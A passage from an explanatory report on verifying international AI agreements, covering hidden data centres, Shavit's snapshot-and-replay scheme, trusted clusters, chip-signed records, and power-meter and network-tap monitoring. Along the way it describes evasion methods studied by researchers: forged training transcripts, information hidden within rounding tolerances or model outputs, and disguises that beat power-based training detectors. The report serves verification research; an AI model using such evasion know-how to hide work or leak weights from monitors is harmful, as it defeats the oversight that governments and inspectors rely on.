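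The next response is to limit unregistered memory. MIRI's draft treaty originally measured a cluster only by its speed. The revised version also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Research workstations and single eight-chip servers would stay exempt. MIRI says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, while Rahman estimates an increase of about 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither increase would stop a rich government, but the change would also force it to run about five times as many sites, giving investigators more purchases and staff to discover.

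Rewards could encourage some of those staff to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate had passed by May 2026, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export controls. Rahman expects rewards to work well against private groups but poorly against states, since a programme run by one government can't easily reach people inside another government's secret project.

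Finally, inspectors could demand access to a suspected site at short notice. Evidence from one small site might expose the rest of the network. Rahman cites as a precedent the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities. The treaty behind them dealt with bases both sides had listed, so it is a weaker precedent for entering a building whose owner denies that it matters. Eighteen inspections a year would also be far too few for a general search, so inspectors would need good leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and covering even the lower number at that rate would take more than 18 years.

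### Employees and intelligence agencies

Many leads on undeclared data centres would have to come from people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and searches for undeclared sites as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. It puts more weight on whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, and counts each as a separate layer of verification. Hiding a building from satellites tends to involve more builders and suppliers, any of whom could reveal it.

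Researchers, officials, construction workers, security guards, chip suppliers and accountants might all know something about a hidden data centre. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, mostly without the people who built and maintained the hardware. If *n* people know about a site and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is:

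1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.5%, the chance is about 92% for 500 people but only 22% for 50. The real chance would probably be lower, because a government would choose loyal staff, watch them and tell each as little as possible. Baker and colleagues also warn that automation could reduce the number of people involved, although people would still have to build and maintain the site.

These methods need little new technology, so states could start them quickly. But whistleblowers need a safe way to contact the verifier, which is hard to arrange where the state controls the network. Encrypted messages don't protect someone whose computer is bugged or whose screen is in view of a camera. Baker and colleagues propose that employers regularly send all relevant staff to a building that the verifier controls, for visits of equal length, so that no one's visit attracts suspicion. Both sides would agree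 in advance on what the verifier may ask, to protect trade secrets. Whistleblowers would receive rewards only if their claims were independently confirmed, to discourage false accusations.

This arrangement hides who spoke during the visit, but it may not protect those people afterwards. If inspectors arrive at a site that only twenty people knew about, the government has a short list of suspects. Reporting a project is therefore more dangerous when fewer people know about it. Baker and colleagues suggest offering asylum, which helps people who can leave the country but not those already under arrest.

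The state could also omit the people who know about the hidden site from its list of relevant staff. The verifier could compare the list with publications and social media, but this would work better for well-known researchers than for electricians.

Interviews might catch people who don't intend to reveal anything, because it is hard for a group to keep a false story consistent. More reliable lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing the technology because governments could abuse it.

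Of the methods that rely on people, only national intelligence works without the other state's consent, and nuclear arms control suggests it would be essential. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. Countries without strong agencies would have to rely on those that have them. Baker and colleagues suggest that, under an agreement between the United States and China, a third country might trust each to watch the other. But it would have less reason to trust an accusation from either, particularly if the accuser kept its evidence secret to protect an informant.

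Governments would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the number of inspections. Both governments' figures were political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections. Negotiators on AI could similarly exempt clusters too small to find, but algorithmic progress would keep increasing what a developer could train on them.

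## Checking that a declared training run is what its owner says

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what they were used for. Training a model to design medicines takes the same hardware as training one to write malicious software, and the two runs may differ only in their code and data. A developer could prove that its declaration is true by handing over the model, the data and the code, but these are its most valuable secrets, and it would be especially unwilling to share them with a rival government.

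Researchers call the party under inspection the prover and the party checking it the verifier. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) assumes a prover that would break the rules only if it could still appear to follow them. Such a prover lets inspectors in and answers their questions. Shavit would treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

### Four claims and six layers

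Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four subgoals, each of which is a claim to check:

| Subgoal | Claim | How a prover might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The prover describes its declared work truthfully | It declares ordinary web text but trains on something else |
| 1B | The declared work obeys the rule | It openly declares forbidden data and hopes nobody notices |
| 2A | The known data centres did nothing else | It runs a secret job alongside the declared ones |
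| 2B | There are no hidden clusters | It keeps chips in a building it never mentioned |

A prover has to defeat only one of these checks and will pick the easiest, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Chip registries and searches for undeclared sites deal with 2B. The other three concern data centres that inspectors already know about.

At a large site, even a small gap in the accounting can hide a large training run. Suppose an operator can account for 95% of the time on 100,000 H100s over 90 days. The other 5% is 10.8 million chip-hours, enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization. The operator could have trained a model above the EU's threshold in what looked like ordinary idle time.

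Baker and colleagues then describe six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a set of methods that could in principle check all four claims by itself, so states that combined several would still have some assurance if one failed.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record and sign what they did | The prover owns the chips and may tamper with them |
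| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between machines | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Readings show how hard the chips worked, and separate chips re-run samples of the declared work | Readings are imprecise, and forged records may pass |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Staff may lie well |
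| National intelligence | Agencies use informants and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The first three would reveal far more than the last three about a particular training run, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined prover could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

### Shavit's scheme

Shavit proposed a method for checking training runs, which later designs have built on and which makes heavy use of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore commit itself to a file by handing over the hash, without revealing the file's contents.

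The scheme has six steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly pauses the work and copies the model weights in the chip's memory. The owner keeps this "snapshot". The chip stores a hash of it where only the firmware can write, or sends the hash to a server that the verifier trusts.
2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of every run. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights at regular intervals. The verifier receives only hashes of these.
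3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to identify the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
5. A "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, re-runs a few segments of the transcript. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
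6. The same cluster tests whether the run obeyed the rule, and only the result leaves the building.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only part of the weights. That part is still millions or billions of numbers, which depend on all the data and settings used up to that moment. A developer would find it very hard to invent a different run that ended in exactly those numbers. The snapshots have to come at random times, since otherwise the owner could load harmless weights just before each one.

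An authentic transcript would let a verifier check the compute totals that today's laws leave unverified. It contains the numbers of parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*), so the verifier could estimate the total as 6*ND* without taking the developer's word for either figure. The cluster could also search the data for forbidden material or measure the finished model's abilities.

One gap in the scheme is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no reliable way to tell these jobs from training and would exempt some chips from the snapshots, which gives a dishonest owner an obvious way to cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors, or saving checkpoints of the simulation and re-running parts of it in the same way.

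### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can sample chips at random, as they would to find missing ones. If 1% of the chips took part in a violation, the chance that 300 checks include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That chance is nearly the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with a million, as long as 1% of them were involved.

An inspected chip must also hold evidence. In Shavit's example, each chip takes snapshots at random times, once every ten days on average, so the chance that it takes at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. Accounting for chips that have no snapshot lowers the chance of detection with 300 checks only slightly, to 94%.

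Smaller violations take many more checks to detect. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the same formula to stored records of a data centre's traffic. They calculate that a verifier would need 3,200 checks to have a 96% chance of detecting false reporting in 0.1% of the records.

Shavit estimates how many chips inspectors would have to check each year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. His largest example has 10 million H100s. The world's stock by late 2026 was probably around 40 million H100-equivalents, so the figures in the table are four times his. The table also uses his assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

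| Size of run | Checks a year, 10 million H100s | Checks a year, 40 million H100s | Inspectors for 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 77,200 | 309,000 | 309 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6,020 | 24,000 | 24 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 58 | 232 | 1 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021, so even the first row is feasible. These figures are optimistic, however. A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit, so the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the size shown. Inspectors would also need access to all the world's chips, and every chip would need firmware that takes snapshots. Shavit conceded in 2023 that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and companies have sold millions more since then.

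### The cost of re-running

Re-running a whole training run would take as much computing as the original. Checking random segments takes less, but still a lot for the largest models. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10²⁷ FLOP into 1,000 segments and invents 100 of them. A verifier who re-runs 30 segments has a 96% chance of finding a false one. Those 30 segments take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would occupy about 1,200 H100s for a year at 40% utilization, so the trusted cluster would itself be a substantial data centre.

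The developer also has to store the checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the training behind scientific papers, reduces the storage needed. It combines the hashes of all the checkpoints from one pass through the training data into a single hash. It then randomly selects the segments to check, and the scientist can delete the checkpoints for the others.

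Shavit expects the overhead of verification to grow in proportion to the amount of computing a developer does, and thinks developers would accept 1% much more readily than 20%.

### Runs that don't repeat exactly

Even an honest developer may be unable to reproduce its own results, because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the answer. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU does thousands of additions at once and may combine them in a different order each time, and the small differences grow over many training steps.

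A verifier can allow for this by accepting a segment if the re-run weights are close enough to the declared ones:

‖*W* − *W*′‖ < *ε*

Here *W* is the declared checkpoint, *W*′ is the result of the re-run, and the tolerance *ε* depends on the number of steps and the normal variation between runs. But an operator can hide information within the tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could conceal about 0.1 bits in each token a model generates for its users, even if a verifier re-ran the work. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to transmit a secretly trained one-terabyte model in less than three days.

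Exact repetition would remove this hiding place, and recent work makes it look much more practical. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that two common programs for running language models already give exactly repeatable results at full speed, provided the operator keeps the right records and the software avoids certain operations whose order is unpredictable. Cankaya also reproduced the results on different hardware by imitating several Nvidia GPUs in software. A verifier can then use the rounding errors to identify which hardware and software the operator really used.

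Developers have also used deterministic systems in large-scale production. DeepSeek has published the deterministic code behind its V4 model, and Cankaya and colleagues report that it loses little speed. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure using Google's own TPUs. Rounding no longer looks like a fundamental obstacle for a developer willing to set up its systems this way.

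The verifier still needs either the same kind of chip as the prover or a way to imitate it. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software costs on the order of 10,000 times as much as using the real one. That would be acceptable for a few short samples but far too expensive for the 30 segments in the example above.

### Invented transcripts

A more serious problem is that the developer might forge a transcript that passes the checks. Shavit's re-running step comes from "proof of learning", a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers show that a model was theirs. *SciCheck* notes that later researchers found ways to forge the method's logs for less than the cost of honest training. A developer evading a treaty would be harder to defend against, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it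 spent on the run.

Some forgeries are easy to prevent. A developer could pass off a trained snapshot as the random numbers a model starts with, or report one long run as many short ones, each beginning where the last ended. Shavit would require every run to start from numbers that a public formula generates from a short seed, so the verifier can recalculate them.

The developer could also be required to commit to its data and settings before training starts, by having the chip record a hash of them. The developer can't yet know what the later snapshots will contain, so it can't tailor a false transcript to match them. This works for ordinary pre-training, but it is much harder to apply to reinforcement learning because the model produces its own training material along the way. Developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning than in 2023.

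Re-running segments can also miss a forger who joins parts of two real runs together. Every segment is genuine except the one containing the join, and a verifier who re-runs 30 of 1,000 segments has only a 3% chance of choosing it. Baker and colleagues therefore want tests that need little compute to be run on all the segments. A sudden jump in the weights would be suspicious, and so would a checkpoint that hasn't memorized the data it was supposedly just trained on, since memorization tends to be strongest for the most recent training data.

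The code itself may be dishonest. A developer could hide finished weights in the "training data" and write a program that copies them into the model. The re-run would match perfectly, although no training had taken place. To prevent this, the verifier could insist that the program follow the standard form of training:

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ)

Each *g* is a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors. *u* is a short, simple rule for turning gradients into an update. The verifier can calculate the gradients with its own code, so a program that only copies weights would fail.

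Nobody has proved that any combination of these tests is enough. Shavit left the design of a secure and efficient method as an open problem, and two years later Baker and colleagues still described the available defences as heuristic, with only limited experiments behind them. The developer must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests it will face, which gives verifiers an advantage. They could keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. This might deter a company that has a lot to lose, but a government could spend years practising against every test it knew or could guess.

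### Trusted clusters

This re-running requires a place where the verifier can test the developer's secret model and data. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the verifier supplies and guards the computers, while the developer controls the surrounding room, including the cables, any radio signals and the people who leave. The developer brings its model and data inside. The only output may be a "pass" or "fail", which is too little information for the verifier to steal the model, however cleverly it designs the tests.

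Fixed tests are the safest for the prover, but their designers have to foresee every trick. Human inspectors could follow up on odd results, though they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do the inspecting, because the parties could erase an agent's memory afterwards.

The hardest part is finding chips that both governments trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing "a tall order". If the verifier uses the same chip model as the prover, and a company in the prover's country designed it, the chip could contain a hidden fault that falsifies the test. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip design and manufacture, which concludes that no single technique is enough against a highly capable adversary.

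Their own proposal tries to avoid the problem by having each side supply some of the equipment and watch the other's through passive optical splitters. These copy the light in a cable without any processor that either side would have to trust. The same approach could control what enters and leaves a cluster that re-runs the work, so the verifier could use the prover's type of chip without trusting it. The proposal is only a design so far, but the researchers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

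Cryptography might one day make the shared building unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes proofs of training as early prototypes. The fastest proof cited in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving a single update of Llama 3.1 405B would take around 11 hours, and large runs have thousands or millions of updates.

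### Records signed by the chip

Another approach is to have the chip itself produce evidence of what it is running. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, support confidential computing, which isolates a program and its data from everyone else with access to the machine, including the owner. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what is running. The processor hashes the software and settings it started with and signs the hashes with a key built into the hardware. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

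Baker and colleagues would extend this to a "workload certificate", a signed statement that a particular model came from particular code and data. If the hardware were secure, a verifier would have much less need to re-run anything. They report that developers have released a limited version as open-source software.

A signature shows which program started, but somebody still has to examine what that program does. For example, approved software could send data to places it shouldn't, because confidential computing doesn't restrict its network connections. A developer could also disguise a model's weights as something else in memory, or delete a certificate it wanted to hide. The chip could help reveal deletions by counting the certificates it has issued, or the verifier could compare the chip-hours on the certificates with the total available.

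Scale is another limitation. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considered the technology suitable for checks on one GPU, but not for training runs that use thousands. That judgement may be out of date, because it relies on an older source and Nvidia had already indicated that it would support larger groups of GPUs in a later generation.

Security is harder to fix, because the prover can keep the chip in a laboratory for as long as it likes. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related security features, across its own products and AMD's. Manufacturers can repair some faults with new firmware, but others are permanent. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Shavit therefore doesn't rely on signatures alone, and also has inspectors check chips for the physical damage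 that most hardware attacks would leave.

### What researchers have built

Liu and Sharma probably built the most complete prototype of 2026. Their software adds a signed entry to a permanent record at every training step, with hashes of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights. It also replays some steps at random to check that the declared training method produced them. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest model, it made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory.

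This shows that continuous records are practical at a modest scale, though the slowdown is close to the 20% that Shavit thought developers would resist. Llama 3.1 405B is about 200 times as large as the biggest model in the test. More importantly, Liu and Sharma designed their system to make research papers easier to trust. Its fast version depends on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and they assume the trainer can't alter or imitate that program. That assumption may be reasonable for a student who wants a place on a leaderboard, but a government's hackers would attack the program first.

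Two other prototypes address customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model and want proof that it did the work:

- *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lets the customer choose small parts of the calculation, which the system repeats inside protected hardware and compares with the company's records. The protected hardware never has to hold the whole run.
- *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses measurements taken during training to help choose which intervals to replay. The auditor has to see the model's states and the training data for those intervals, which a rival government would not be allowed to do.

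*OVIG* (2026), which also concerns outsourced training, discusses alternatives to replay. It finds that cryptographic proofs still require too much computation for routine training of large models, and considers signed hardware records important but incomplete.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs an engineer's training job and returns the model with a signed record that others can check. So far, the platform handles only models that work with images or tables of data.

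For subgoal 1B, the UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined that used confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets. This is the nearest precedent for a trusted cluster, but all the participants wanted it to work. Researchers have also begun to test the sensor layer on real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for example, uses measurements from an Nvidia H200.

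These projects borrow the central ideas of Shavit's scheme, but none combines snapshots in firmware, random inspections and a cluster that two rivals trust. Baker and colleagues list what is still missing: software on the chip that can find the model and data even when a developer disguises them, tests that expose code and data designed to fool a re-run, and the first small trusted clusters. They propose starting with prototypes and pilots, then having the best available experts attack them, and only then moving to mass production. As of early 2025, little or no work was under way on most of these tasks, partly because security researchers rarely have to assume that a chip's designer, manufacturer, owner and user are all working together against the verifier.

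*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods it covered needed years of research, and listed mutually trusted data centres among those that governments should start on early. In the meantime, it argues, governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors greater access. Inspectors who may enter a data centre, count its chips and temporarily read its code rely far less on cryptography or secure hardware. But the developer has to reveal more, so governments that wanted an agreement within a year or two would have to decide how many of their companies' secrets they were willing to expose.

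## Power meters and network taps at the data centre

Even if inspectors verify every declared training run, the same chips may have done other work that nobody declared. An inspector who doesn't trust the chips or their software can still use power meters to measure the chips' electricity use and network taps to copy the data that enters and leaves the building. Owners could add both to existing data centres.

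### Accounting for a whole site

Compute accounting for a site starts with an estimate of how much work its chips could have done in a given period. The verifier checks samples of the work that the operator declared, subtracts the declared work from the estimate, and investigates whatever remains.

Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days (2.59 million seconds) with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization:

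10,000 × (2.59 × 10⁶) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the operator's declarations add up to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the expected total, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is unexplained. That is too little to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the same fraction at a site ten times as large would be enough for two models at about that threshold.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. If the chips ran at 31% of their peak speed, the declared work accounts for all of the computation. If they ran at 50%, 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is unexplained, more than a third of the total. Baker and colleagues note that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the software.

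An honest operator can also have a large gap between the computation it declares and the computation its chips perform, because developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

Baker and colleagues set out three ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chips:

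| Approach | Total to be explained | How declared work counts towards it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Hours for which chips were active | Declared operations, converted to chip-hours at a high utilization | Honest but inefficient operators can't explain all their hours |
| Estimate operations from power | Operations inferred from energy use | Declared operations, plus a limited allowance for repeated ones | Energy per operation varies |
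| Match patterns | Hours for which chips were active | Hours whose power use or data traffic fits the declared work | Somebody has to establish what each workload's pattern looks like |

The first approach assumes high utilization so that an operator can't gain hidden capacity by working more efficiently than the verifier expected. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help inefficient operators improve, though a government may not want to help a rival's engineers in this way.

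Some governments already collect some of the necessary information. In China, data-centre operators report their capacity every quarter, and inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). Provincial authorities also inspect electricity and traffic meters. These statistics show how much computing a region could do, but not what the computing was used for. IAPS proposes that American cloud providers calculate each customer's compute, compare it with the hours billed, and report to BIS twice a year. This would help against dishonest customers, but it relies on providers to report honestly.

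### How much an energy total can prove

Every operation takes energy, but the amount varies, so the same reading on a trusted electricity meter can reflect very different amounts of computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested Nvidia's A100 and found that one operation can take from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even among 16-bit operations, the energy varies twofold with the data.

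They derived a limit on the hidden work that a perfect meter could fail to rule out. Let *h* be the share of the chip's peak 16-bit capacity that the declared work takes up. As a share of the same capacity, the hidden work can't exceed the smaller of:

2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*)

The first expression is the energy limit, which rises with *h* because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy that work should have taken. The second is the time left on the chip, doubled because an A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Both equal 1.16 when *h* is 0.42. In this worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work amounting to 116% of everything the chip could have done with 16-bit numbers.

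That figure is an upper limit, and real workloads may never reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran honest and dishonest workloads that used the same total energy, and the dishonest ones included hidden work using up to 41% of the chip's capacity. If this held for the site with 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could equal the site's whole expected output.

Re-running the declared work would show how much energy it should take. That would lower the ceiling from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, and no method of determining that from outside is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the ceiling stays at about 1. Further assumptions about what kind of work an operator would want to hide lower the ceiling to 0.059. These measurements come from individual A100s, and nobody has extended the calculation to a whole data centre, where cooling and other equipment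 would add uncertainty.

### The rhythm of training

Changes in power use over time carry information that the total doesn't. In synchronous training, the usual method for large models, each chip processes its share of a batch, then all the chips exchange results before any starts the next step. They draw about 30% less power while communicating than while calculating. The cycle takes roughly a second, and because thousands of chips go through it together, the whole building's power use rises and falls with it.

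Inference has no such shared rhythm, because the software constantly adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones. The amount of work therefore changes irregularly from step to step, and power use fluctuates, but not at one steady frequency.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for this rhythm using only simulated data. In the simulated data centre, the main job took 90% of the computing power and was either a large training run or inference. Several smaller training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background in both cases. The detector had to identify the main job from five minutes of readings.

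A real training run speeds up and slows down, for example when a chip overheats, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The detector instead uses a technique from sonar. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. Then it looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

*V* = (1/36) × (Σ*L* − Σ*d*)

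*L* is the strength of the chosen frequency in a frame, on a logarithmic scale, and *d* is the number of steps the frequency moves from one frame to the next. A strong rhythm that drifts slowly scores higher than random fluctuations, whose strongest frequency makes large jumps between frames.

The detector's threshold was set to give false alarms in 1% of windows. At that setting it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when their rhythm drifted widely. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of moderately drifting ones. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. The detection rate fell to a third with one reading a second.

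A 1% false-alarm rate is still high for continuous monitoring, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows and an innocent data centre would trigger about three alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined each day's results and set a much stricter limit of one false alarm per thousand data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, so even simulated figures are an advance.

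They also tested eight ways of disguising a run, and only one of them hid a large share of the five-minute windows. They tried that one in two versions:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows missed | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute needed for the same result | 267% | 93% |

The second version is better for a cheating developer in every respect. Most of the runs that survived the first day would probably have escaped this test however long it continued. The developer would still need 93% more compute, or almost twice as many chip-hours. Only about 10²⁴ of the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained at the example site would count as useful training. However, Kimpson and colleagues measured these overheads on a language model with just 30 million weights, and careful tuning reduced the 93%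 to 81%.

The simulation is the main reason for caution. Its model of training follows published measurements, but the researchers invented the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with a real data centre. Some data centres may also install batteries to protect the grid from sudden swings in demand, which could smooth out the rhythm before it reached the meter. The verifier would then have to put a meter between the batteries and the chips.

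Other regular work can also set off the detector. In a separate test, it flagged inference requests that arrived at regular intervals as training almost every time. It also can't distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted fine-tuning, and it wasn't designed to detect training without synchronized steps. Reinforcement learning may be a growing blind spot, since much of its compute goes into generating attempts, which is a form of inference. An alarm is a good reason to ask for the operator's records, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that no training took place.

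### Measurements closer to the chip

A sensor on a single chip picks up much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, including an idle chip. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Updates to a model's weights were especially easy to recognise, because the chip waits for its memory during them and draws less power.

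The researchers also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28–69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. For three of the disguises, it detected at least 99% of the recordings. For the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% once the researchers added a rule to detect the weight update.

Chips also have built-in counters that track measures such as power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguised workloads. The classifier also mistook about 3% of other work for training, which could mean about 300 wrongly flagged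 chips at a site with 10,000.

Counters need no new hardware, but the operator's software reads them and could report false values. They therefore best suit a cloud company that wants to know what its customers are doing, because a customer usually controls only its own programs. A government checking another government's data centre would need its own probes or chips that protect the readings from tampering.

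These classifiers have to learn what forbidden work looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026, describes a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like instead. The verifier records the chip's current during that work, and the monitor then flags anything that looks different. In tests on one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for all but about half an hour, so the data are consistent with as many as six false alarms an hour during inference.

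The original recording is the weak point. If it leaves out a type of permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms and the mistake is obvious. If it includes training, the monitor may miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with training they arrange themselves. The experiment used one small model, while a commercial data centre may run many models under constantly changing demand, and each model would need its own recordings.

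All three experiments measured much more than a meter at the building's entrance could, but installing and guarding a probe on each of 100,000 chips would be a lot of work. Precise measurements could also expose the operator's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the devices on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do, and let the owner take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. For routine monitoring, a meter that takes infrequent readings of each building or row of machines seems the better compromise, with probes kept for sites where something looks wrong.

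### Recording what enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues would place network taps where a data centre connects to the outside world, in what they call a Secure Gateway Device. Their aim is to stop an operator from getting the results of secret work out of the building. The gateway would work as follows:

1. Every cable that carries information in or out passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway replaces arbitrary numbers in the address and control information attached to each packet of data. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the numbers nor the timing can carry a hidden message.
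3. It calculates hashes of the packets' contents and sends only these to the verifier, who notes the time.
4. The operator stores the contents themselves.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching contents to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work really produces them.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because the optical splitters let the operator confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and let the verifier confirm that the gateway follows the rules. To generate a random number, each side commits to a number before learning the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither can choose the result.

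The operator would have to store all the traffic for as long as the agreement required, though Cankaya and colleagues expect this to cost very little compared with the data centre. Their simulation handled only about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed, so closing the gap looks like an engineering problem.

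The gateway doesn't measure the computing inside the building, so an operator could train a forbidden model there and wait for a chance to remove it. Guards would have to stop anyone from carrying out a disk, and inspectors would have to look for hidden radio links and signals sent through the power cables. Information hidden in the model's ordinary answers remains the largest known leak, unless the operator makes those answers exactly repeatable.

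Smaller leaks are harder to eliminate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could send out about 1,000 bits a day by faking equipment failures. Sending a one-terabyte model at that rate would take some 22 million years, but a short message would take a day. The gateway is therefore much better at keeping a model in than at stopping someone from secretly using it to answer an important question. Cankaya and colleagues say that guarding against such use would require other checks on how the chips are used.

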